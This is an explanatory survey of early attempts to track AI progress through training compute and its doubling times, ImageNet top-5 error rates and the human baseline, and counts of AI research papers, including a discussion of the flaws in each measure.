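# Tracking AI progress by compute, paper counts and hardware use: the early trend reports and what they showed

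## What can be measured when people track AI progress?

Between about 2014 and 2022, researchers, companies and civil-society groups tried to measure how fast artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing. They counted the mistakes that programs made on a yearly image-recognition test, research papers, the graphics chips that research groups used, and the arithmetic operations that went into building a single system. Some of their trend reports were little more than a chart and a few paragraphs, but later researchers built on the figures and disputed them.

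The people behind the reports complained of a shortage of facts. In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked what the ratio of hype to real progress was, and found no good single place to look up the best results in the field. Yoav Shoham, the Stanford computer scientist who conceived a statistical report called the AI Index, said in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that "we are flying blind" because the data needed to evaluate what was going on was missing.

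The measured speed of AI progress depends heavily on what one counts. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubles about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. An index they built from test scores doubled in 2.5 to 3 years.

### Inputs, activity and results

Inputs are the computing, data, researchers' time, money and ideas for better methods that people put into making an AI system. Activity is how busy the field is, and its usual signs are papers, conference attendance and new companies. Results are what the finished systems can do, which in practice means their scores on tests.

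The line between activity and the other two is partly a convention. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) separated "volume of activity" (how much) from "technical performance" (how good), and filed venture capital under activity, although money is also an input. Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as an output of research, on a par with test scores, which is reasonable for economists because papers are what research groups produce. But a count of papers doesn't directly measure what any machine can do, which seems a good enough reason to keep papers and test scores separate.

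Before most of the trend reports appeared, Brundage (2015) argued in *Modeling Progress in AI* that a serious account of progress would have to relate inputs to results. It would include hardware as one variable and the scale and quality of human research effort as another. The supply of training data might also matter. The account would also have to state how separate tests relate to one another. Brundage preferred the plural "states of the art" because the best result on an ordinary computer is distinct from the best result on the world's largest cluster. Most trend reports of the following years were simpler and often plotted one quantity against time.

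People care about results, but results are the hardest thing to put on one chart. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, the tracker that Eckersley and Nasser built for EFF, lists problems (such as recognising images), one or more metrics for each problem, and the dated scores of particular programs on each metric. One image test is scored by the percentage of correct answers, another by the fraction of wrong answers, and video games by points. A sum or average of these numbers means nothing by itself.

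Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, explain in more detail why AI progress is hard to measure. Different tasks use different units, and equal gains in the same unit can be unequal achievements. Raising accuracy from 89% to 94% removes fewer than half of the errors, whereas raising it from 94.99% to 99.99%, also five points, removes all but about one in 500. There is no common measure for comparing the difficulty of different tasks. Researchers also tend to report scores without the computing power used, so readers can't tell whether a gain came from a better method or a bigger computer. Finally, tests stop being useful sooner because programs reach human level on them faster. This took 15 years on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 7 years on the ImageNet image test, and 9 months on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

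Most test scores are also capped at 100%, so they can't keep growing exponentially, whatever happens to the underlying ability. Douglas and Verstyuk tried to get around this with an index that combines 8,858 pairings of a task with a dataset, much as a stock index combines share prices. It rises when a score improves and also when researchers introduce a new test. The index can therefore grow indefinitely, but part of its growth comes from researchers adding tests rather than from better scores. Its growth rate also depends on how the pairings are weighted.

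Inputs and activity avoid most of this problem. A program that plays Go and one that translates French have no test in common, but one can count the arithmetic operations used to build each and plot both totals on the same axis. One can also add papers on vision to papers on theorem-proving, although the total gives a landmark paper and a minor one the same weight. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the best-known of the trend reports, named algorithms, data and computing as the three factors behind AI progress. It called computing "unusually quantifiable" and the other two difficult to track. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, gave much the same reason for studying computing and used it as a proxy for progress.

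The inputs that are easiest to count aren't necessarily the most important. *AI and compute* listed influential work that had needed very little computing, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design underneath today's language models. OpenAI estimated that training the transformer took nearly 900 times less arithmetic than training a production translation system on its main list, though its estimate for that system was rough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2024 survey, asked researchers how much progress the previous decade would have lost with only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, the fall in the price of computing, work on datasets, funding, and better algorithms. Cheaper computing came first, but the answers for the five inputs were close enough to suggest that it wasn't the dominant cause. So many respondents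 answered exactly 0% or 100% that some may have misunderstood the question.

### What a training run is, and how to state its size

Most of the systems in the later trend reports are neural networks. A neural network is a large formula made of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products, transforms the sum slightly and passes the result to the next layer. In an image classifier, the inputs describe the pixels and the outputs are scores for the possible labels.

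Most of a network's parameters are weights, which nobody sets by hand. These reports usually start with AlexNet, which won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. The challenge was a yearly competition, held from 2010 to 2017, with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports that AlexNet had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters.

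A training run is the computation that sets a network's parameters from data. The program feeds the network some examples, compares its output with the correct answers, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process with more examples. AlexNet's run went through the whole image collection about 90 times. Using the finished network, which engineers call inference, takes additional computing. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that inference already accounted for most of the computing used for neural networks, so a figure for training covers only part of the total.

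Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a computation uses, and in these reports it nearly always means the operations in one training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. OpenAI counted every addition and multiplication regardless of precision, and acknowledged that this made the name a slight misnomer. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because many authors write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the rate.

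Training runs involve so many operations that OpenAI used a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the number of operations performed in a day at one petaflop/s (10^15 operations per second), which comes to 8.64 × 10^19, or roughly 10^20. OpenAI estimated that training AlexNet took between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

The chips matter because most multiplications within a layer are independent, so a suitable chip can do many at once. Engineers designed the graphics processing unit, or GPU, to draw images on a screen, a job that also splits into many small independent calculations. NVIDIA (2015), in a post about the ImageNet challenge, credited this parallelism with making AlexNet's training possible. NVIDIA sells GPUs and had an interest in saying so, but academic accounts agree. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) reported in *The Computational Limits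 of Deep Learning* that moving neural networks to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012.

After that, much of the growth came from using more chips. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days. According to Thompson and colleagues, NoisyStudent, an image classifier from 2019, also trained for six days, but on about 1,000 TPUs, chips that Google designed for neural networks.

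Analysts can therefore count compute at several levels. OpenAI chose compute per model over the speed of a single chip or the capacity of the largest data centre, because it thought compute per model was the most likely to track how powerful the best models were. Analysts still use the other levels for other purposes. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s, a data-centre GPU from NVIDIA. That total covers the whole industry, so it doesn't show the size of any one training run.

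### Doubling times, logarithmic charts and Moore's law

The trend reports usually state growth as a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. Suppose that a quantity grows by a factor *g* over a period *t*. The number of doublings in that period is ln *g* / ln 2, and dividing the period by the number of doublings gives the doubling time *T*:

T = t × ln 2 / ln g

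For tenfold growth in a year, *t* is 12 months, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 10 is 2.303, so *T* is about 3.6 months. OpenAI said its trend grew roughly tenfold each year and its fitted line had a doubling time of 3.4 months, so the two statements agree.

A doubling time is fairly insensitive to errors in the quantity itself because it depends on the quantity's logarithm. OpenAI reported growth of more than 300,000 times, which is about 18 doublings, and aimed to have each estimate right within a factor of 2 or 3. If the true growth had been three times smaller, there would have been between 16 and 17 doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would have been 3.7 months instead of 3.4. An error in the length of the period carries over to the doubling time in full, as does an unlucky choice of first and last system that makes the period unrepresentative.

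Growth on this scale does not fit on an ordinary chart. If the point for AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 Go program at the far end of OpenAI's comparison, were one metre above the baseline, AlexNet's would be about three thousandths of a millimetre above it. A logarithmic axis gives every multiplication by ten the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means that the growth rate has changed. The chart is harder to read precisely, because an error by a factor of three moves a point by only about half the height of a tenfold increase.

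Some charts, including those in which Thompson and colleagues plot test error against compute, have logarithmic scales on both axes. A straight line on these charts instead means that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. With a slope of −0.1, for example, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the remaining error.

Most of these reports compare progress with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Authors often restate this more loosely as a doubling of computing performance, and Douglas and Verstyuk note that FLOP/s per dollar also doubles at roughly the same rate. A two-year doubling gives growth of about 11 times over the seven years from 2012 to 2019, which is the figure Hernandez and Brown used for comparison.

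Moore's law is a useful yardstick mainly because of cost. Thompson and colleagues point out that for decades computing power per dollar grew about as fast as computing power per chip, while the compute used by neural networks grew in proportion to hardware performance, so the cost of running these models stayed largely stable. Compute can therefore grow at the pace of Moore's law without a larger budget, but faster growth requires a better-suited kind of chip, more chips, longer runs or more money. By 2020 they were writing of the "last vestiges" of Moore's law, so a two-year doubling may overstate how much ordinary chip improvement delivered in the most recent years.

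### The main reports in order

- August 2015: NVIDIA charts the falling error of the ImageNet winners beside the growing number of entries that used GPUs.
- June 2017: EFF opens its tracker of test results across many AI problems, which it stopped updating after that year.
- 2017: the first AI Index gathers measures of activity and of technical performance in one report.
- May 2018: OpenAI estimates a 3.4-month doubling time for the compute of the largest training runs since 2012, and later extends the series back to 1959.
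- May 2020: Hernandez and Brown find that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute.
- July 2020: Thompson and colleagues relate compute to test performance in five areas of deep learning.
- February 2022: Sevilla and colleagues refit the compute trend on a larger set of systems and find a doubling time of about six months since 2010.

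## What did the early ImageNet charts show?

The ImageNet charts plot the share of photographs that the best program in each year's contest mislabelled. The share fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017. Every team could train on the same images and the organisers kept the test answers secret, so the scores are easier to compare than most figures in AI research. The charts have flaws, though, and some common interpretations depend on how one draws the curve.

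### How the contest worked

ImageNet is much larger than the set of images used in the contest. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, a review of the contest's first five years, its organisers Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) counted 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories in the full collection. None of the contest's 1,000 categories contains another, so the list has "beagle" but not "dog". Paid online workers voted on whether each candidate picture from search engines showed the named object. Difficult categories needed more votes, so five people might have to agree that a picture showed a Burmese cat, far more than for a cat.

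Besides the training images, the contest had 50,000 validation images and, from 2011 on, 100,000 test images. Teams got labels for the training and validation images, and used the validation images to check and adjust their programs. They got the test images without labels, and uploaded their programs' guesses to a server that scored them.

Each picture has a single official label, even if it shows several things. For this reason a program may name up to five categories per image, and it makes an error only if the official label isn't among them. The top-5 error is the share of test images on which this happens:

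error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here *N* is the number of test images, and *d*ᵢⱼ is 0 if guess *j* for image *i* matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Because the formula takes the minimum, one match out of five guesses is enough. According to the ImageNet (2012) rules, the aim was to avoid penalising a program for identifying an object that was in the image but not in the label. Random guessing gives an error of 99.5%, the same as one entry in 2014.

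The organisers also tried top-1 error, which allows one guess, and a "hierarchical" error, which counts confusing two dog breeds as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a container ship. The entries ranked in the same order on all three measures, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error.

### The winners from 2010 to 2017

*ILSVRC2017 overview* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) charts the winning error for all eight years. The table's figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones come from Eckersley and Nasser's tracker. All are for entries that used only the training images the organisers provided.

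| Year | Winning team or system | Top-5 error | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and university partners | 28.2% | Hand-designed image features, support vector machine |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | Fisher vectors, linear support vector machines |
| 2012 | AlexNet (team SuperVision) | 16.4% | Convolutional network with 60 million parameters |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Average of several large convolutional networks |
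| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Deeper and wider convolutional network |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | Much deeper convolutional networks |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | Deep convolutional networks |
| 2017 | SENet (team WMW) | 2.25% | Combination of "squeeze-and-excitation" networks |

The first two winning systems classified images in stages. Researchers wrote formulas to describe features of small patches of an image, such as edges and textures. A program then condensed the descriptions of all the patches into one long list of numbers. A Fisher vector is one such list, which records how the patches in one image differ from those in a typical image. A support vector machine, a method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups of examples, then used the list to classify the image.

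AlexNet learned its features from the colour values of the pixels instead of using hand-designed ones. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect a pattern learned in one corner anywhere else in the image.

The runner-up in 2012 had an error of 26.2%, nearly ten points behind AlexNet and slightly worse than the winner of 2011. The Xerox team, which had won in 2011 with an error of 25.8%, had an error of 27.1% in 2012. The organisers had replaced 90 categories with breeds of dog for the 2012 test, which may have made it harder, but the results show little sign that the older methods were still improving. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used convolutional networks.

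Russakovsky and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the rankings by repeatedly drawing random samples from the test images and recalculating each team's error. GoogLeNet's 99.9% confidence interval ran from 6.40% to 6.92% and the second-placed team's from 7.05% to 7.60%, so even this small lead was statistically significant. They also noted that the images hadn't changed since 2012, so more training data can't account for the fall in error from 16.4% to 6.7%.

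In their other analysis, the organisers took the best result that any entry had achieved in each category between 2012 and 2014. On this generous measure, 121 of the 1,000 categories had no errors, while accuracy on the hardest was only 59%. Hard categories included "velvet", "hook", "water bottle" and "restaurant". The organisers concluded that the dataset was far from saturated, with plenty of room for programs to improve. That was a fair conclusion in 2014, but the winning error fell by another two-thirds in the next three years.

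### The human score

Many ImageNet charts have a horizontal line at about 5% for human error, which comes from one person's results. Russakovsky and colleagues report on two annotators. The first, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper, practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. According to Karpathy (2014), his screen showed 13 sample pictures for every category, and he averaged about one image a minute.

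On the same 1,500 images GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8%, so the trained human was still more accurate in 2014. Over a third of the human's errors came from confusing closely related categories, such as dog breeds, and about a quarter from not knowing that the right category was on the list. GoogLeNet had more trouble than the human with small or thin objects and with photographs altered with a colour filter.

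In February 2015 *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a Microsoft paper, reported an error of 4.94% and claimed the first published result better than the human error of 5.1%. The human figure came from a sample of 1,500 images, so the gap amounts to two or three images. The result was a tie, because a sample of that size gives the human figure a 95% margin of about 1.1 points either way. The paper also cautioned that it had not shown machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general.

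The measured human error rate depends more on who takes the test than on the margin of error. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five untrained people take the test, and their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. Russakovsky and colleagues looked at the 204 images that both of their annotators had labelled and found an error rate of 2.4% when they counted an answer as right if either person got it. Human error on this test could be almost anywhere between 2% and 26%, depending on who takes it and how hard they try. In a 2015 update, Karpathy similarly described human accuracy as a trade-off between effort and error.

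The single figure has lasted anyway. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5% as the error of a trained human.

### EFF's chart

EFF wanted to know, mainly for policy reasons, which problems machine learning had solved, which it was close to solving and which remained hard. It hoped to learn which types of AI it should start to engage with on legal, political and technical safety questions, and to help journalists and policymakers anticipate risks.

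Eckersley and Nasser took their data from blog posts, review articles and websites that already tracked a single field, and used research papers where these had gaps. Their sources included Rodrigo Benenson's site on computer vision results, a list of AI milestones by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, and the Swedish Computer Chess Association's records. Merging them was laborious, and the published notebook still lists object-detection results that its import program skipped.

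EFF's ImageNet table has nine rows, each with a date, a system, an error and a source. Eight are for the yearly contests, and one is for an April 2015 result marked "withdrawn". For 2014 the table mistakenly lists the runner-up, VGG, at 7.4% instead of the winner, GoogLeNet, at 6.7%. This small mistake makes the error appear to fall by a factor of 1.6 that year, when the official results give nearly 1.8.

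Other tables in the same notebook also include results that didn't set records. The one for CIFAR-10, a smaller image test, lists dozens of papers, including one from 2015 that scored below the results of 2011. A reader would have to pick out the record-setting papers before comparing this table with the ImageNet one.

EFF asked researchers to correct and extend the collection, but it has since archived the page that Eckersley and Nasser built.

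### Problems with the data

Validation error can look better than it should, because teams can see the validation labels and pick the settings that do best on them. The gap between validation and test error can be tiny, though. In ImageNet's full 2017 results, one team reported validation errors of 4.75% and 4.81% for two entries, and their errors on the hidden test images were 4.75% and 4.86%.

Ensembles make a bigger difference. An ensemble averages the predictions of several separately trained networks, so that some of their mistakes cancel out. In 2017, one team had an error of 6.5% with a single network and 4.6% with its best ensemble, while another team gained less than 0.2 points. Some sources give the error of the 2015 ResNet as 4.49% and others as 3.57%. The first figure is for a single 152-layer network on the validation images, and the second is for an ensemble on the test images.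 Error charts also don't show that an ensemble of six networks takes about six times as much computing to train and run as one of them.

Some teams trained on images beyond the official data. AlexNet's error was 16.4% with the official data alone and 15.3% with extra pictures from the wider ImageNet collection, and both figures are quoted as its result. AI Impacts used the 15.3% figure to date when machines overtook untrained people. To date when they overtook a trained person, it compared ResNet's validation error with a human test error. The official figures give the same years for both milestones. From 2014 the organisers ranked entries that used outside data separately.

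The best-known problem is the row that EFF marked "withdrawn". In early 2015 several companies were competing over tenths of a percentage point. AIwire (2015) gives Microsoft's 4.94% on 6 February, Google's 4.8% on 11 February and 4.58% from Baidu, the Chinese internet company, on 11 May. ImageNet (2015) then found that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit to the server at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March. The limit of two submissions a week per team would have allowed about 48 over the whole period.

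Repeated submissions matter because each score reveals a little about the hidden labels. A team that tries many versions and keeps the best one is partly selecting for luck. With 100,000 test images and an error near 4.6%, chance moves a score by about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 submissions were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's lead over Google was 0.22 points. Baidu's versions probably shared most of their mistakes, which would reduce the effect of luck, but deliberate tuning against the scores could increase the advantage from repeated submissions.

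Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quotes Matthew Zeiler, whose company Clarifai had won the competition in 2013, calling Baidu's conduct exactly the reason for a hidden test set. Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake, and the organisers banned it for a year. Discarding Baidu's result barely changes the trend, since the next official winner had an error rate of 3.57%.

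Wrong labels limit how far the error rate can fall. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found that five, or 0.3%, were plainly mislabeled. This hardly mattered when the best error rate was 28%, but it is more than an eighth of an error rate of 2.25%.

Debatable labels are more common than wrong ones. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) shows a picture labeled "projectile" that one could reasonably call a missile, and a picture of a stage labeled "acoustic guitar". Allowing five guesses helps with such images, but a program can still miss the label. Of the 1,500 pictures in the human comparison, GoogLeNet failed on 24 because they showed many objects and gave little indication of which one the label meant. Adding the five pictures with wrong labels gives 29, or 1.9%. Karpathy put the lowest achievable error at about 2%.

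If that is roughly right, the 2017 winner had almost no room left to improve. A network could still get below this floor, though, because it may have learned the labellers' habits from more than a million labels and so be able to guess which object they would have chosen.

### The same fall on three scales

An error rate can't go below zero, so the ImageNet curve had to flatten eventually. How fast progress looks in a given year depends on how one measures the change.

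The simplest way is to subtract one year's error from the last, which gives the fall in percentage points. One can also divide last year's error by this year's, so that halving the error always counts the same. Park and colleagues used relative falls of this kind to describe the last two contests. A third way is to use log-odds, which for an error *e* is

log-odds = ln((1 − e) / e)

The log-odds of a correct answer is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one. It is 0 at an error rate of 50%, about 2.2 at 10% and about 4.6 at 1%, and it has no upper limit.

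| Contest year | Fall in percentage points | Previous error ÷ new error | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.4 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| 2012 | 9.4 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| 2013 | 4.7 | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| 2014 | 5.0 | 1.75 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 3.1 | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 1.19 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.29 |

In percentage points, the improvement in 2012, AlexNet's year, was nearly twice that of any other year. By the other two measures, it comes third, behind 2015 and 2014, when the error fell by a larger proportion. The usual picture of one great leap in 2012 followed by smaller steps therefore comes partly from measuring in percentage points. AlexNet was still a turning point because it changed the method that nearly everyone used.

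The slowdown after 2015 is more robust, since it appears in all three columns. Log-odds rose by about 0.56 a year from 2012 to 2015 and by about 0.24 a year from 2015 to 2017.

Even so, the slowdown could come from the labels. Suppose that 2% of the images are impossible to get right except by luck. The avoidable error then fell from 0.99% in 2016 to 0.25% in 2017, a fourfold improvement and the best of any year in the series. If the share is 1%, the improvement is only about 1.6-fold. Nobody knows the share precisely enough to choose between these numbers, so the last part of the curve is very little help in judging how fast image recognition was improving.

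### What an error chart leaves out

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (2018), by Martínez-Plumed, Brundage and others, made a broader criticism. It argued that performance charts leave out the resources used to achieve the results, including data, compute and human effort.

The early ImageNet charts partly accounted for training data but not for compute. The main contest held the training images fixed, and Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric in their tracker to measure what a program could learn "given training data of type Y". The error formula doesn't include compute, and the EFF table has no column for it. Later researchers had to work out separately how much of the gain came from bigger computers and how much from better methods.

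The records contain little evidence of human effort. Park and colleagues count 29 entries in 2012 and 172 in 2016. The extra entries partly explain why the best score improved, and they took a great deal of skilled work. But the number of entries is a poor measure of effort, because one entry might be a year's work and another a small variation submitted the same afternoon.

EFF could also have replied that it was asking the narrower question of whether software can do a task at all. That is a sensible question for a civil-liberties group, because a capability that is expensive today may be cheap in a few years. The reply is much weaker if someone extends the curve into the future. If the fall in error depended on rapidly growing budgets, it would slow when budget growth slowed, and readers could not tell this from the chart.

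### ImageNet today

The organisers held the last classification contest in 2017, so the last official winning result is an error rate of 2.25%. Later results come from research papers, whose authors usually test their own systems on the public validation images. AI Impacts noted in 2020 that results were still improving, though more slowly than before.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* presents the winning error rates as a fair proxy for the field's progress in those years and describes the benchmark as having essentially served its purpose by 2017. ImageNet is now mostly of historical interest as a measure of the best AI systems, but a fixed score on it is still useful as a target, as AlexNet's was for Hernandez and Brown.

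## What did counts of research papers show?

All the paper counts from these years show AI research growing, but their implied doubling times range from about nine months to just over six years. They differ mostly because analysts used different definitions of an AI paper, searched different databases and compared different years. Several of the counts reached a wide audience, and readers took them as evidence about which country was ahead in AI or what kind of chip the world needed.

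### Deciding what counts as an AI paper

A research database holds millions of papers, so analysts need a rule that a program can apply. The simplest is to count every paper whose title or abstract contains a keyword or phrase such as "deep learning", the usual name for work with neural networks of many layers. Anyone can repeat the search, but it misses papers that describe the same work in other words and includes papers that mention the phrase only in passing.

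Another rule uses the subject categories that authors choose for their own papers on arXiv, a website for preprints, which are papers made public before or alongside formal publication. Authors pick one or more categories, and volunteer editors check the choice. Computer science has 40 categories, including cs.AI for artificial intelligence and cs.CV for computer vision. Authors know their papers well, but a category may be broader or narrower than the subject an analyst wants to count, and the count misses papers that never appear on arXiv.

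A topic model finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, without a list of terms fixed in advance. An analyst then decides which groups correspond to the subject and has to judge how strongly an abstract must match for the paper to count. Very short abstracts give the program too little text to work with.

*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, measured how much the rule for identifying AI papers matters by running four methods on 72 million publications from 2010 onwards. One was a keyword search with 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. Another scored each paper by how closely its text resembled descriptions of scientific fields, drawn partly from Wikipedia. A third was a classifier, a program trained on arXiv's categories to recognize AI papers. The last grouped papers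 that cite one another and accepted a whole group if most of its papers seemed to be about AI.

| Method | AI papers found | Share of papers at top AI conferences that it found | Share of its AI papers with a Chinese institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 50% | 44% |
| Similarity to field descriptions | 2.72 million | 44% | 41% |
| Classifier trained on arXiv | 2.71 million | 81% | 38% |
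| Citation groups | 1.73 million | 76% | 35% |

Three of the four totals are close, but the methods often selected different papers. About 5 million publications met the criteria of at least one method, and only 595,000 met the criteria of all four.

The conference test somewhat overstates the classifier's accuracy, because many of the conference papers were also in its training data. Also, not every paper at an AI conference is clearly about AI. The classifier rejected a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which is hard to call a mistake. Even so, a list of terms that specialists had compiled by hand missed half of the papers at the leading AI conferences.

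A method can miss many papers and still give a usable total, if it wrongly includes about as many as it misses. Recall is the share of true AI papers that a method finds, and precision is the share of the papers it returns that really are about AI. Together they give the size of the error:

papers counted = true number × recall / precision

Schoeberl and colleagues found that, on arXiv, the keyword search had a recall of 62% and a precision of 79%, so its count would be about 78% of the true total. The classifier had a recall of 87% and a precision of 89%, which would bring its count within about 2% of the true total, although one in nine of the papers it returned was wrongly included.

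A count that is off by the same proportion every year still gives the correct growth rate, even if the error is large, because the error cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. Keyword searches are risky because the share of relevant papers they find changes as terms go in and out of fashion. If half of the relevant papers used a phrase in one year and all of them used it a few years later, the count would double even if the number of relevant papers stayed the same.

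### The first AI Index

The 2017 AI Index counted computer-science papers indexed under the term "Artificial Intelligence" in Scopus, a commercial database of abstracts. According to Stanford's announcement of the index, *New artificial intelligence index tracks the emerging field* (Myers, 2018), one of the main findings was a ninefold rise in AI publishing over 20 years, or a doubling every 6.3 years.

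The index also showed how much the rest of science had grown since 1996, a comparison that most later counts lack. Computer-science papers had increased about sixfold, and papers in all fields more slowly. AI papers had increased ninefold, so AI's share of computer science had risen by about half in two decades. Most of the rise in AI papers is therefore what one would expect of an average branch of computer science.

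Stanford HAI also describes an "exploratory" measure in the 2017 report, the AI Vibrancy Index, which was meant to express the liveliness of the field in one number. It put the yearly figures for papers, course enrolment and venture capital on a common scale and averaged them. Myers compares the AI Index as a whole with gross domestic product and the S&P 500. Those measures have a natural unit because goods and shares have prices, but the Vibrancy Index had no similar basis for deciding how many students should count as much as one paper.

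An average of this kind tends to follow whichever series grew most. Myers reports that the number of papers grew ninefold in 20 years, venture capital sixfold since 2000, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine-learning course 45-fold in 30 years. If all three had grown over the same period from the same starting value, the combined index would have risen twentyfold, and three-quarters of its final value would have come from the Stanford course. Shoham himself said the first report was still very centred on the United States.

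### Nesta's study of deep learning

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, studied the narrower question of how far deep learning had spread through computer science. Its analysts began with about 134,000 arXiv papers in computer science and in the statistics category for machine learning. They looked up each title in the Microsoft Academic Graph, a much larger database, to confirm that the paper had appeared in a journal or at a conference and to find its authors' workplaces and its citation count. About 90% of the titles matched.

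The matching kept out junk, which anyone with an arXiv account can post, but it could also exclude legitimate work. The database accepted only exact titles, so the study could miss a paper whose authors had renamed it between preprint and publication. It could also miss good papers that no journal had yet published, which would affect the most recent years more than earlier ones.

To find the deep-learning papers, Nesta tried two topic-modelling programs with different settings. One, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each abstract as a mixture of topics and estimates their proportions. It sorted the vocabulary into 100 topics, and the analysts judged two of these to be about neural networks or deep learning. They counted a paper if either topic had a probability above 10%, which is very roughly 15 words of a 150-word abstract. They deliberately chose a low threshold to include papers that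 merely discuss the method, although they also called the threshold conservative.

Of the 116,730 papers in the data, 10,674 (9.1%) had some deep-learning content. Among papers from 2017, the share was almost 20%. The overall share is lower because it covers a decade in which deep learning was rare for most of the time, and the number of deep-learning papers began to climb steeply only around 2014. The overall share therefore describes the accumulated literature but understates how common deep learning was when Nesta wrote.

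Deep-learning papers were concentrated in ten categories, which held 94.5% of them but only about a third of all papers. By these figures, roughly a quarter of the papers in those ten categories involved deep learning, compared with less than 1% in the others. Computer vision, sound and language were prominent among the ten, and researchers in all these fields had previously put much effort into designing features by hand.

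Nesta defined high adopters as categories where deep learning made up more than 10% of papers in 2016 and 2017. The Artificial Intelligence category (cs.AI) was not among them. The analysts found that it consisted mostly of papers on older approaches based on logic and probability, conceptual papers, and papers on AI's social effects. Counting only cs.AI papers would therefore have missed most of the rise of deep learning.

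*Deep learning, deep change* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018), a follow-up by the Nesta researchers, used the other topic-modelling program and found about 15,000 deep-learning papers, or 11% of the collection. A stricter cut-off left 1,604, reducing the count by a factor of nine, as large as the rise that the AI Index had found over 20 years. The researchers read a sample from each set, thought that the papers in both were about equally relevant, and kept the larger set.

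Their conclusion that deep learning was spreading is still fairly secure, because it depends on shares of papers rather than totals. In the follow-up, deep learning's share rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, and the result was similar when the researchers kept only the most cited papers of each year. The share rose in nearly every category of computer science. This is about the best evidence of diffusion that paper counts produced in the period. It shows that people in many fields found the method worth trying, but it doesn't measure how much better their programs became.

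### The White House count

In October 2016 the White House released the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* from NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates government research on computing. As evidence that AI research was expanding, the plan cited a count from Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. The number of articles mentioning "deep learning" had increased sixfold from 2013 to 2015, doubling about every nine months. The plan added that the United States no longer led the world in the number of such articles, or in the number that other papers had cited at least once.

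The plan presented the sixfold rise as "one indicator" of growing research. News outlets turned the comparison of countries into a ranking. According to the World Economic Forum's *The US used to be the world leader in this key area* (2016), China had become the world leader in deep-learning research, with around 350 articles in 2015 compared with about 260 from the United States. *China overtakes US in quantity of AI research*, a Washington Post article in the South China Morning Post, described two countries pulling ahead of the others in a "research race". Futurism's headline, *China Has Overtaken the U.S. In AI Research*, makes the broadest claim, but the article's first sentence limits it to journal articles containing either of two phrases.

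Those phrases were "deep learning" and "deep neural net", the latter with any ending. They miss some of the most important work. The title of the AlexNet paper contains neither, because "convolutional" stands between "deep" and "neural". The sixfold rise in two years must also partly reflect the name becoming more popular. Neural networks were decades old by 2013, and researchers who had described their work in other terms had good reason to adopt a label that editors and funders were starting to recognise.

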